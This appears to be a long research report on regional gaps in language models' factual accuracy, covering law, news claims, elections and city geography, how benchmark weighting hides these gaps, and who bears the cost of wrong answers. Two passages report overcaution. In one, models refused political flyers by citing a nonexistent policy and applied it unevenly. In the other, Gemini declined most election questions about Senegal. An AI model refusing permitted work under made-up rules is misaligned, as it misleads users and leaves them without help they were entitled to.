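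Some of these differences are due to chance, since each country had only about 120 questions. The scores have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, or about 5 after subtracting the part expected from chance. Some countries may also have had harder questions than others. Some of the data come from an international programme of health surveys that mostly covers poorer countries, so Seychelles and Uganda probably had different questions. Even so, the scores show no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew more about Africa's richer countries.

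Models can also do badly on rich countries outside Africa. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) is a multilingual test on which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 68% and 79% on region-specific questions. Models did no better than chance on about 14% of the questions most closely tied to a region, but the share was 37.5% for Qatar, 36.8% for Israel and 34.2% for Ghana. Qatar has far fewer Wikipedia articles than its wealth would suggest, which fits the idea that web presence matters more than income.

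Israel's figure rests on 117 questions and falls to 10.3% when a broader set is included. Models did significantly worse than chance on most of the Qatari questions they failed, which could mean that they had learned the same error or that some of the official answers are wrong.

Studies of public opinion give another reason not to rely too much on income. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models estimated how much support people in each country think climate action has. Their errors were smaller in richer countries and in countries where more people use the internet. But GDP per person explained only 11–27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model, and internet use explained 8–24%. Internet use is also an imperfect measure of web presence, since people can be online without writing much about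 where they live.

Models can also appear to do better on more developed societies because the data for those societies are easier to guess. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with people's ratings of how acceptable certain behaviour is in 150 everyday situations. All four models, including GPT-5, had smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But those societies also tended to have more typical norms and to differentiate more between situations, and both features were associated with smaller errors. Adjusting for these features removed most of the relationship with development, and in some cases all of it. Estimating norms is different from recalling a published figure, but the same problem could affect statistics. A country's unemployment rate is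 easier to guess if it is close to the world average, even if the model's training data contain little about that country.

The evidence that web presence affects accuracy therefore comes mostly from outside these country tests. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with deleted documents showed that repetition affects recall of trivia, and Smith and colleagues found a similar relationship for academic topics. Web presence would explain why Greenland, Bermuda and perhaps Qatar do badly despite their wealth, but it does not obviously explain why Claude Opus 5 did so much better on Uganda than on Seychelles. Uganda has far more people and probably far more web text in total, while Seychelles may well have more per person. The total should matter more for a model learning facts about a country, yet population had almost no relationship with error in WorldBench. Population is only a rough measure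 of the amount of text about a country, and neither measures how often the particular figure in a question appears.

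## Errors about local law, news, politics and city geography

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit, whether a news story is true, or what an election is about than to ask for a country's fertility rate. Models are more accurate about some places than others on these subjects too. The gaps are mostly smaller than the 30 points between Nigeria and the United States in NaijaFacts, and some go against the usual pattern. Several of the researchers suspect that differences in web presence cause the gaps, but none measured this.

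### The same legal problem in three cities

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, gave three models the same 100 legal problems, setting each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. They took the problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic, and removed any wording that revealed the original location. One problem was how long a landlord can hold a deposit after the lease ends.

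The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from late 2024. For each question, they had to give an answer, cite the exact legal provision and summarise it. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most common response, leaving 900 to grade. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries.

An error counted as minor if the summary was mostly right, for example if the model cited the subsection next to the correct one. Anything worse was major. In one response about Sydney, a model cited a section on parole as the rule for defendants who fail to appear in court.

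| Response | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46% | 35% | 29% |
| Minor hallucination | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Major hallucination | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| No written law applies | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Major hallucinations were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles, and all three models made the fewest for Los Angeles. Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that does not exist. When the models got the law wrong, they usually named a real act but got the section or its contents wrong, so a tenant who checked only that the act existed would not notice the error.

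Curran and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained on more text about Californian law, because California has 39 million people and New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has 8 million. They couldn't check this because the developers don't publish their training data, but they found some support for it within Australia. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales.

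The results by subject fit this too. On employment, which national law mostly governs in Australia, the hallucination rate was 41% for Sydney and 43% for Los Angeles. On housing, it was 79% for Sydney and 55% for Los Angeles.

London may have done worse than Los Angeles because its laws are spread across more acts. California puts most of the relevant rules into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A family dispute in Los Angeles usually comes under the California Family Code, but one in London could come under the Children Act, the Child Support Act or the Matrimonial Causes Act, so a model has more chances to pick the wrong one. Population does not explain London's worse result, because the acts that models cited most for London apply at least throughout England and Wales, which have about 60 million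 people, far more than California.

Similar names could also cause errors. Several other Australian states have their own Residential Tenancies Act with different section numbers, which might help explain why the models never got the New South Wales Act fully right. The choice of questions may also have favoured Los Angeles, because most people who post on the Reddit forum are probably American and describe problems that American websites often discuss.

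The more often a model repeated a response across its ten attempts, the less likely that response was to contain a hallucination. A tenant who asks twice and gets two different section numbers therefore has good reason to look up the law.

### True and false claims in the news

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024), an early test of news claims, found a large gap between regions. It used 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true and came from established newspapers, and half were false ones that the news agency AFP had debunked. Half of all the statements dated from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

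They asked 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each statement was "true", "false" or "unclear", and counted "unclear" as wrong. The table covers the 300 older statements, which the models could have learned about in training. The first column averages two versions of each model.

| Region | Average of four versions | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 86% | 96% | 88% |
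| Asia-Pacific | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Europe | 75% | 86% | 78% |
| Latin America | 70% | 86% | 76% |
| Middle East | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| Africa | 58% | 64% | 48% |

Average accuracy was 79% for the Global North and 65% for the Global South. The Global North here includes all of Asia-Pacific, so it contains some poorer countries. Each region has only 50 statements, too few to distinguish Europe's accuracy from Latin America's, but the 28-point difference between North America and Africa is too large to be explained by chance alone.

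The statements differed between regions, so the African ones may have been harder. GPT-4's score on them may also have dropped between the March and June versions partly because the June version was more cautious. Across all regions, it labelled 42 true statements "unclear", up from 9 in March, and accepted fewer false ones, so users would have received less help but also fewer false confirmations.

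Recency mattered more than region. In a regression on all 600 statements, the odds of a correct verdict were about 36% lower for the Global South than for the Global North, but about 50% lower for statements from after the training cutoff than for earlier ones. Both estimates are less certain than they appear, because Mirza and colleagues asked about each statement five times and entered every response in the regression separately. A model without web search can't know about events after its training, so a news test can show a gap between two places just because the claims about one of them are newer.

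#### Caution and error in nine models

Qazi and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated clearly true or clearly false, in 47 languages. They tested nine models, from small versions of Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview. In most prompts, they gave the claim and asked "Is this true?" in the same language, as an ordinary user might. Responses hedged with words such as "probably" did not count as verdicts.

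The small models gave verdicts readily and were often wrong. The smallest, Llama-2 7B, gave verdicts on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of them were correct. Since 59% of the claims were false, a program that called every claim false would have been right about as often. Up to 89% of GPT-4o's verdicts were correct, but it sometimes gave verdicts on fewer than 40% of claims. The model o1-preview had the best balance, giving verdicts on 72% of claims and getting 84% of those right. At late 2024 prices, it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than 10 cents for the smallest models.

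To compare regions, the researchers chose 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South, half of each set true and half false. Five of the models, including o1-preview and all three sizes of Llama 2, were between 6.2% and 12.1% less accurate on claims about the Global South than on those about the Global North. GPT-4o was 3.9% less accurate, which could be due to chance.

How often the models gave a verdict differed more. GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two of the larger open models gave between 22% and 28% fewer verdicts on claims about the Global South. This reduced the total number of wrong verdicts from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so someone checking rumours about Kenya would have received fewer false answers than someone checking rumours about Canada, but also much less help. The two smallest Llama models gave only about 12% fewer verdicts on claims about the Global South,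 and a larger number of wrong ones.

Qazi and colleagues suggest that training data skewed towards the Global North may explain the gap, but they did not measure this. Language is another possible cause. They kept each claim in its original language, and many claims about the Global South were probably in Hindi or Portuguese, on which the models were somewhat less accurate than on English. The comparison therefore mixes errors about a place with errors that reach people who use a particular language. Newer models, especially those that search the web, could behave quite differently.

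### Elections, rights and public services

People often want an explanation, which is harder to grade than a true-or-false verdict. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) collected short descriptions of 30 topics in 15 countries, such as Britain's National Health Service, the caste system in India and elections in Egypt. They questioned the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, in English and local languages during 2025. Experts then scored each description from 1 to 5 for factuality, neutrality, balance and tone.

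Brazil and Egypt scored highest for factuality, at 4.38, followed by Canada and Japan at 4.25. Mexico, Romania and Colombia scored lowest, between 3.75 and 3.81. Dragomir and colleagues say scores were higher for countries with more English-language coverage and better documented institutions. However, they did not measure either factor, and Brazil and Egypt are not obvious examples of such countries.

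Their explanation for Egypt is that international human rights groups and foreign reporters have documented one of its two topics, the treatment of LGBTQ people, for decades. Several chatbots gave detailed accounts of police entrapment and of the laws used to prosecute people. On West Papua, a region of Indonesia with a long-running independence conflict, the chatbots tended to write vaguely about tensions and leave out much of what local reporters describe. If this explanation is right, the amount of text about the topic matters more than the amount about the country, as Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia.

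The scores are weak evidence about countries in general, because each country had only two topics and the topics differed in difficulty. Britain's were the health service and immigration, while Colombia's were corruption and political violence. One country's expert graders may also have been stricter than another's.

Contested politics can also make chatbots' answers worse, even on well-documented subjects. Answers about France scored only 3.50 for balance, the same as those about India, although the web has a great deal of text about French secularism. Chatbots described the principle and mentioned disputes over headscarves but often left out the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that restrict religious dress and organisations. They described low spending and staff shortages in Romania's hospitals but mostly omitted the fatal fires that dominated national coverage. The researchers had asked for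 brief descriptions, so some of these omissions may reflect a choice about what to include.

#### Elections in Senegal and the United States

Chatbots did much worse on practical questions about Senegal's November 2024 parliamentary elections. *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, by the African pro-democracy network AfricTivistes, put 14 questions to five chatbots in French and Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language. Of the responses, 21% were fully correct, 18% were partly correct, 26% were wrong and 6% were off-topic. The remaining 29% did not attempt an answer.

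Gemini declined 93% of the questions and sent users to other sources. Copilot had the most correct answers, at 32%, but 36% of its answers were wrong. Answers were wrong or partly wrong only slightly more often in Wolof (47%) than in French (41%).

The test had no comparison country, so it can't show that Senegal was worse off than anywhere else. Recency was part of the problem, as AfricTivistes found that none of the chatbots was up to date on the latest political developments. Chatbots also make many errors about elections in the United States, where coverage is abundant. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. The rate for Grok, xAI's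 chatbot, was almost 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The questions and models differ too much from those in Senegal for a direct comparison.

#### Refusals about restrictive governments

In August 2026, ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern* reported warnings that inconsistent answers on politics could undermine Africans' trust in chatbots. Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist, said far less text exists online about Cameroon's Anglophone crisis or Ethiopia's Tigray conflict than about comparable Western events. Ahmed Inuwa Sanni, founder of the organisation Locally Led Development, also mentioned scarce data but said there was no single cause, since developers' safety policies affect the answers too.

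This coverage is based on *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of these requests for five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% for five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The study tested no African country and did not measure factual errors.

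Scarce text does not obviously explain this difference, because the restrictive group includes China, which is the subject of an enormous amount of text, and the other group includes Chile. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause but suggests that training data, later training or deliberate restrictions might all contribute.

Some refusals contained what look like false statements. Models refused to write flyers criticising leaders such as Xi Jinping on the grounds of a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A user could not easily tell that the policy did not exist or that the model applied it unevenly.

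When chatbots answer questions about African crises, they cite mostly international organisations. In an analysis republished by allAfrica (2026), Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations that four chatbots gave in answers to humanitarian questions about ten African countries. Only 5.5% came from organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8% came from the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. The answers could still be accurate, since UN reports may well be the best source for some figures. But a chatbot that relies on these reports will probably have less information about events that international organisations did not cover.

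### Shops and streets in six cities

A test of city geography found little difference between famous cities and less documented ones. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 2,100 multiple-choice questions for each city, built from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and a database of businesses. Some questions ask which of several places exists in the city. Others ask about relations between places, such as which roads intersect, or about attributes, such as the length of a road. The wrong options include invented names and "none of the others".

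The researchers first tested models on Beijing, London and New York, then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, a city in Bolivia, as examples of places with less information online. They inferred this partly from income, without counting any online text. The table averages the published scores of the seven models tested on all six cities.

| City | Existence | Relations | Attributes | Overall | Random guessing |
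|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 41% | 47% | 46% | 34% |
| Sucre | 48% | 35% | 44% | 42% | 35% |
| Beijing | 41% | 40% | 45% | 42% | 36% |
| Kabul | 47% | 34% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
| Cairo | 45% | 35% | 41% | 40% | 37% |
| London | 42% | 37% | 40% | 40% | 37% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about underrepresented cities. New York did score higher than the underrepresented cities, but London scored lowest of the six, and Sucre scored slightly higher than Beijing. The three famous cities averaged 43% and the other three 41%.

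On questions about how places relate to each other, scores followed the expected pattern and were higher for each of the famous cities than for Cairo, Kabul or Sucre. On questions about whether a place exists, scores for those three were higher than for Beijing and London. One possible reason is that volunteers have mapped less of Kabul and Sucre, so the places on the map are more likely to be well known. A random selection from London's map would include thousands of ordinary cafés and side streets.

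The low scores everywhere may also explain why the gap is so small. Hardly any web pages state which side streets meet in London, let alone in Kabul. If the models lacked most of these facts for all six cities, they would have been guessing in every city.

### How the gaps compare

| Subject | Measure | Better-served places | Worse-served places | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistics | Correct answers | United States, 50% | Nigeria, 20% | 30 points |
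| Law | Responses without a hallucination | Los Angeles, 55% | Sydney, 39% | 16 points |
| News claims, 2023 models | Correct verdicts | Global North, 79% | Global South, 65% | 14 points |
| City geography | Correct answers | New York, Beijing and London, 43% | Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, 41% | 2 points |

Los Angeles and Sydney are both rich and English-speaking, but the gap between them is about as large as the gap between the Global North and the Global South on news claims. Tests that compare only rich and poor countries would not detect it. The gap between a Californian city and a city in a poor country with little legal text online could be much larger, but Curran and colleagues did not test such a city.

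Some of the differences between subjects come from the form of the questions. A model will rarely guess a fertility rate correctly, but it can guess the answer to a true-or-false question correctly half the time. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts about one place and 30% of those about another, and guesses the rest. On true-or-false questions, it would score 80% and 65%, so a 30-point gap in knowledge would produce only a 15-point gap in accuracy. The gaps on news claims and city geography may therefore understate how much less the models know about some places.

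Smith and colleagues' test of academic references compared topics, not countries, so it gives no gap to set beside these.

Law would be a good subject for measuring web presence directly, because legal websites usually cite acts and sections by name, which makes pages about each provision easier to count. Comparing error rates for widely and rarely discussed provisions within one city would help to show whether errors come from a shortage of text or from the difficulty of finding the right rule among 78 laws.

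## What an overall accuracy score can hide

An overall score averages accuracy over all the questions in a test. Widely used factual tests contain far more questions about the United States and Europe than about anywhere else, so a model could become much less accurate about the rest of the world while its overall score hardly changed.

### How the questions set the weights

If a test's questions fall into groups by place, the overall score is a weighted sum:

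overall score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on group 1, w₁ is that group's share of the questions, and so on for all k groups. The shares, or weights, add up to 1. If a group has 5% of the questions, getting all of them wrong lowers the model's overall score by at most 5 percentage points.

The people who write and select a test's questions determine how much each country counts toward the overall score. In ListQA, the test of lists drawn from Wikipedia tables, 7,049 of the 9,045 questions (78%) are about the United States, and none are about any other North American country. Africa has 3% of the questions and Asia 7%, although about 60% of the world's people live in Asia. Fifteen other countries have about 120 questions each, which suggests a quota and gives India and Portugal about the same weight.

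The share of questions on each topic matters in the same way. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that travel was the easiest of their eight topics for every model they compared and lifestyle the hardest. Travel and lifestyle each make up only 5–6% of the test, so neither affects the overall score much.

### Colombian towns in SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 to test how well language models recall facts. It has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all of them and found that 362, or 8.4%, refer to the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded.

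The other 234 questions about the Global South make up 5.41% of the test. If a model's accuracy on them fell by 30 points, its overall score would fall by only 1.6 points. A developer could easily dismiss that as chance, because the 95% interval for a score near 50% on a test of this length is about 1.5 points either way.

The 117 founding dates alone make up 2.7% of the overall score. Improving from 0% to 100% on them would raise a model's score as much as improving from 0% to 50% on the 234 questions about the rest of the Global South.

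Zahra and colleagues trace the founding-date questions to one contributor. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because OpenAI did not release identifiers for the question writers. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 founding-date questions and say only that SimpleQA's near-duplicates often seem to come from the same person. They suspect that the way OpenAI rewarded contributors encouraged repetition.

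Other parts of the audit rest on a disputable rubric, which gives each question up to two points for each of six supposed cultural failings. Two of these, demanding a single answer and relying on written records that oral tradition could not replace, are almost unavoidable in a test of short factual answers.

Two people also applied the rubric to 52 questions and often disagreed. The audit measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even after they had discussed their differences, the results were:

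- 0.44 on whether a question assumes a Western frame of reference
- −0.24 on whether it puts individuals ahead of communities
- −0.40 on whether it leaves out the Global South or treats it in colonial terms

Zahra and colleagues accept that the last two measures need more work. Their claim that every question depends on English-language records is doubtful, because 72 of the source links lead to Spanish Wikipedia articles about Colombian municipalities.

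The counts by country do not depend on the rubric, and the Colombian count is supported by a similar total from Haas and colleagues. However, the audit's counts are inconsistent. It lists 2,891 questions about the Global North, 1,201 that mention no place and 234 about the Global South outside Colombia. These already add up to 4,326, which leaves no room in the total for the 128 Colombian questions, so at least one of the first two counts is probably too high.

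### Regions in MMLU and other tests

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers have used for years to compare models. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had at least three people review each of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. Reviewers judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that required regional knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe.

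Most MMLU questions, such as those on mathematics, don't require knowledge of any particular place. By these figures, only about 3% of the sample requires knowledge of a region outside North America and Europe. A 30-point fall in accuracy on those questions would lower the overall score by less than one point.

Singh and colleagues also translated MMLU, so the test is now available in 42 languages, including English and Yorùbá. The Yorùbá version can show whether a model works less well in that language, but it shows very little about a model's knowledge of Nigeria, because the questions that require knowledge of a region are still mostly about North America.

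The choice of questions also affected how models ranked. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on a mixed sample and then on separate sets of questions. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on questions that required no cultural knowledge, compared with 5.7 on questions that did. The questions requiring cultural knowledge are mostly about the West, so these changes do not show which model is best on questions about Africa or Asia.

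Older tests have a similar bias. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) found that most of the people and things named in such tests were located in North America and Western Europe. The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ and 31% in StrategyQA, two sets of yes-or-no questions.

### Four ways to weight the same answers

Suppose a model is 60% accurate about North America and 40% accurate about everywhere else. ListQA gives North America a weight of 78%, so the model's overall score is 0.78 × 60 + 0.22 × 40 = 55.6%. North America, including Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, has about 7.5% of the world's people. If the score is weighted by population instead, it is 0.075 × 60 + 0.925 × 40 = 41.5%.

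The table adds two other weightings. The 30% share of queries is invented, because developers rarely publish the share of users' questions about each region.

| Weights | North America's weight | Score | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 78% | 55.6% | How well does the model do on this set of questions? |
| Countries, each equal | 12% | 42.4% | How accurate is it about a typical country? |
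| Population | 7.5% | 41.5% | How accurate is it about the country where a typical person lives? |
| Actual queries | 30% | 46.0% | How often do current users get a correct answer? |

An overall score can hide errors however countries are weighted. Equal weights give Tuvalu as much influence on the score as India. If countries are weighted by population, India and China make up more than a third of the total, so a model could be wrong about every Pacific island state with almost no effect on its score.

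Query weights depend on who already uses the model. Zahra and colleagues examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and found that 76.3% were in English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. They cite an estimate that English speakers make up 25.9% of internet users. The conversations are a few years old and show users' languages, not the places they asked about, but they suggest how far a model's users can differ from the world's population. People in Chad may also avoid a chatbot that is often wrong about their country, which would lower Chad's weight further.

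A tester can't fix an unbalanced test just by changing the weights. ListQA has three questions about Nigeria, which has about two-thirds as many people as the United States. If the tester weighted countries by population, each Nigerian question would count roughly 1,600 times as much as each American one, and a single lucky guess could visibly change the overall score. The test would need many more questions about Nigeria.

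Matching a test to real queries is also difficult, even for a company that has the data. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a set of Google tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, including one with 2,104 questions for models to answer from memory. They started with questions that reflected the interests of many users. Because these questions tended to be too easy and about popular topics, they chose the least frequent topics and kept only questions that were hard for a group of open models. They also required every answer to be in Wikipedia, which rules out many local facts. These choices make sense for a difficult test of recall, but the score no longer estimates how often users get correct answers.

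### The case for a single score

Measuring accuracy reliably for every country takes far more questions than measuring it overall. Estimating accuracy to within 5 points takes about 385 questions per country, or roughly 75,000 for 195 countries. SimpleQA estimates overall accuracy more precisely with only 4,326 questions.

An overall score can also barely change when many questions are removed. Haas and colleagues removed SimpleQA questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, including most of those about Colombian founding dates. This cut the test by 38%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only fell from 55.1 to 54.4. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.) The repetition in SimpleQA therefore did little to distort this model's result. However, the removals may have had effects that cancelled out, because Haas and colleagues favoured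 questions that three other models had got wrong when choosing which near-duplicates to keep.

If the test questions match what users ask, the overall score estimates the share of all queries that the model answers correctly. The score is fair in one sense, because each query counts equally, whoever sends it. A developer who wants to reduce the total number of wrong answers should pay attention to it.

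But the same stability means the score barely changes when a problem affects a small group. The score can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a second model is 55% accurate about every place. The first model scores higher with ListQA's weights, by 55.6% to 55.0%, but lower when places are weighted by population, by 41.5% to 55.0%. A health ministry in Nigeria that chose by the published score would pick the first model, which is 15 percentage points less accurate about Nigeria.

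Two models with nearly the same overall score can differ widely on the individual tests. Google's overall FACTS score is the average of four tests, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 52.0 and Claude 4.5 Opus 51.3. On questions answered from memory, o3 scored 57% and Claude 31%. On keeping to the contents of a supplied document, o3 scored 36% and Claude 62%. Cheng and colleagues publish all four results, so readers can see these differences.

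Disaggregated evaluation reports results for each group of places or people as well as the average. It would be needed even if the overall score perfectly reflected real queries, because an average can't show whether errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on questions about a few countries.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. The factual accuracy sections of two major cards from September 2026 give overall results but do not break them down by country or region.

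Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, whose questions span 41 topics. It gives the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) and the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Readers can't tell whether the additional wrong answers were mostly about particular countries.

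The card's section on languages also reports averages for Fable 5.1, which scored 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages and 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. Anthropic states that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but these averages do not show by how much. If accuracy in one of the 42 languages fell by 30 points, the Global MMLU average would drop by only 0.7 points. A high Global MMLU average is also weak evidence of knowledge about most of the places where people speak those languages, because so few of the questions are about those places.

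OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often Astra makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. These conversations are closer to real use than exam questions, but OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use.

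The weights in this test come from users' error reports. Users can report only the mistakes they notice, and they are less likely to notice one when asking about an unfamiliar place. Errors about little-known places could therefore be rare in the test even if they are common in practice.

The clearest figures on how accurate Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are about Nigeria come from outside tests such as NaijaFacts, which covered older models from both companies. Other developers may publish more detail than these two do.

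## Who pays for the wrong answers

A wrong answer harms people who rely on it and wastes the time of those who catch it. People who ask about places with little web presence probably lose more per question than the gaps in accuracy suggest, because they have fewer ways to catch an error. Wrong answers can also harm people who never used a chatbot, such as the owner of a guesthouse that a model describes wrongly. But people with few other sources of information may also gain the most from a chatbot, even one that makes many mistakes.

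### Calculating the loss for a group

For a group of people, such as everyone who asks about Nigeria, the expected loss is:

expected loss = N × (e × u × L + k + d × v)

- N is the number of questions the group asks.
- e is the share of answers that are false.
- u is the share of those false answers that the users don't notice.
- L is the average loss when somebody acts on an unnoticed false answer.
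- k is the average cost of checking, spread over all the questions.
- d is the share of questions that the model declines.
- v is the average value that a user loses when the model declines.

Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions about each of two invented countries, Verda and Tolma. The model gives false answers to 10% of the questions about Verda, and users don't notice 30% of these errors. For Tolma, 15% of the answers are false, and users don't notice 60% of the errors.

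| Per 1,000 questions | Verda | Tolma |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 100 | 150 |
| False answers that users miss | 30 | 90 |
| False answers that users notice | 70 | 60 |

The error rate is only 1.5 times as high for Tolma, but people asking about Tolma end up believing three times as many false answers. If each one does the same harm, the total harm to them is three times as large.

Tests such as WorldBench and NaijaFacts compare answers with reference values and involve no users, so they can't show how u differs between countries. One reason to expect a difference is that a user can usually catch a wrong fertility rate for the United States with a second search, but for Nigeria may have to find the right table in a long PDF report.

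#### When checking is worth the cost

A check that always exposes a false answer is worth making when it costs less than e × L. If acting on a false answer costs $50 on average, a check is worth up to $5 for a question about Verda and $7.50 for one about Tolma.

Now suppose that checking an answer costs $2 in Verda, for a few minutes of searching, and $10 in Tolma, for a bus ride to a government office. Verdans should check every answer, at $2 per question, while Tolmans should check none and accept an average loss of $7.50, almost four times as much. Someone who saw only that Tolmans don't check might think they were careless. In practice, people seldom know a model's error rate, so some will check too little and others too much.

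#### When declining is better

Declining to answer reduces the harm from false answers but leaves users without the information they asked for. Of the two models compared earlier on 100 questions about Tolma, the first gets 45 wrong and declines 5, while the more cautious one gets 5 wrong and declines 75. If users believe 60% of the false answers, they believe 27 from the first model and 3 from the second.

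The first model leaves users without an answer to 23 questions, including 18 where they notice that its answer is false. The second, more cautious model leaves them without an answer to 77. It therefore prevents 24 harmful errors but leaves 54 more questions unanswered. That trade is worthwhile only if a harmful error is more than 2.25 times as bad as having no answer, which is surely true for a drug dose but probably not for the name of a football ground.

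#### What the averages leave out

Because the formula multiplies averages, its estimate can be far too low if errors are concentrated on important questions. Suppose that 900 of Tolma's 1,000 questions are casual and 100 concern law or health, and that a mistake costs $1 on a casual question and $500 on the others. The 90 unnoticed errors then cost about $4,600 in total if they are spread evenly, but about $22,500 if half of them concern law or health.

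Counting losses in money also makes poor people's losses look small. A wasted $20 trip matters far more to a household living on $5 a day than to one living on $100 a day. A comparison between countries should report losses relative to income as well.

### Who bears the loss

Residents probably ask most of the everyday questions about a place, so they get many of the wrong answers. Local knowledge helps them catch some of these. Someone in Ibadan, for example, would notice if a chatbot named the wrong state governor. But living in Nigeria doesn't help anybody recognise a wrong child mortality rate, nor does living in Sydney help a tenant notice that a chatbot has cited the wrong section of a tenancy act.

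Travellers, aid workers and foreign analysts lack local knowledge, though some of them have paid databases or colleagues on the ground. A traveller who gets a wrong bus timetable loses a day. If an aid agency plans vaccine deliveries using a child mortality figure that is too low, the loss falls on families in the district, who go without vaccines, and the agency may never find out. Since the agency doesn't bear that loss, it has less reason to pay for a check.

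A model's errors can harm people and businesses that never asked it anything. If a chatbot tells travellers that a guesthouse has closed, the owner loses bookings but can't see the conversations, so they don't know there is an error to correct or complain about. A calculation based only on users' losses leaves out this harm. The guesthouse could also lose customers without any false statement, because models rarely mention some places, as Schwöbel and colleagues found for countries.

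Local institutions do much of the correcting. When a chatbot gives the wrong requirements for a land permit, land office staff have to explain the right ones to people who arrive with the wrong papers. Chatbots also create work when they decline to answer and send users to other sources, as Gemini usually did in AfricTivistes' test, because somebody has to run those sources and keep them up to date.

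An office can publish a correct page, which helps chatbots that search the web. But the page may do little to improve what a model recalls without searching, since models that continue training on new material retain few facts about rarely mentioned subjects. The office would also have to update the page whenever the rules change.

Developers lose mainly when users notice errors and complain or leave. In the example above, users notice 70 false answers about Verda and 60 about Tolma. If they complain equally often, a developer who counts complaints will conclude that the model is slightly better on Tolma, although people there believe three times as many false answers. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to where remedies are needed, whatever share of the bill developers ought to pay.

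### How many people ask, and what they ask about

People in poorer countries use AI less, which lowers their total loss from wrong answers but not their loss per question. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The gap was 12.1 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. The second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next update.

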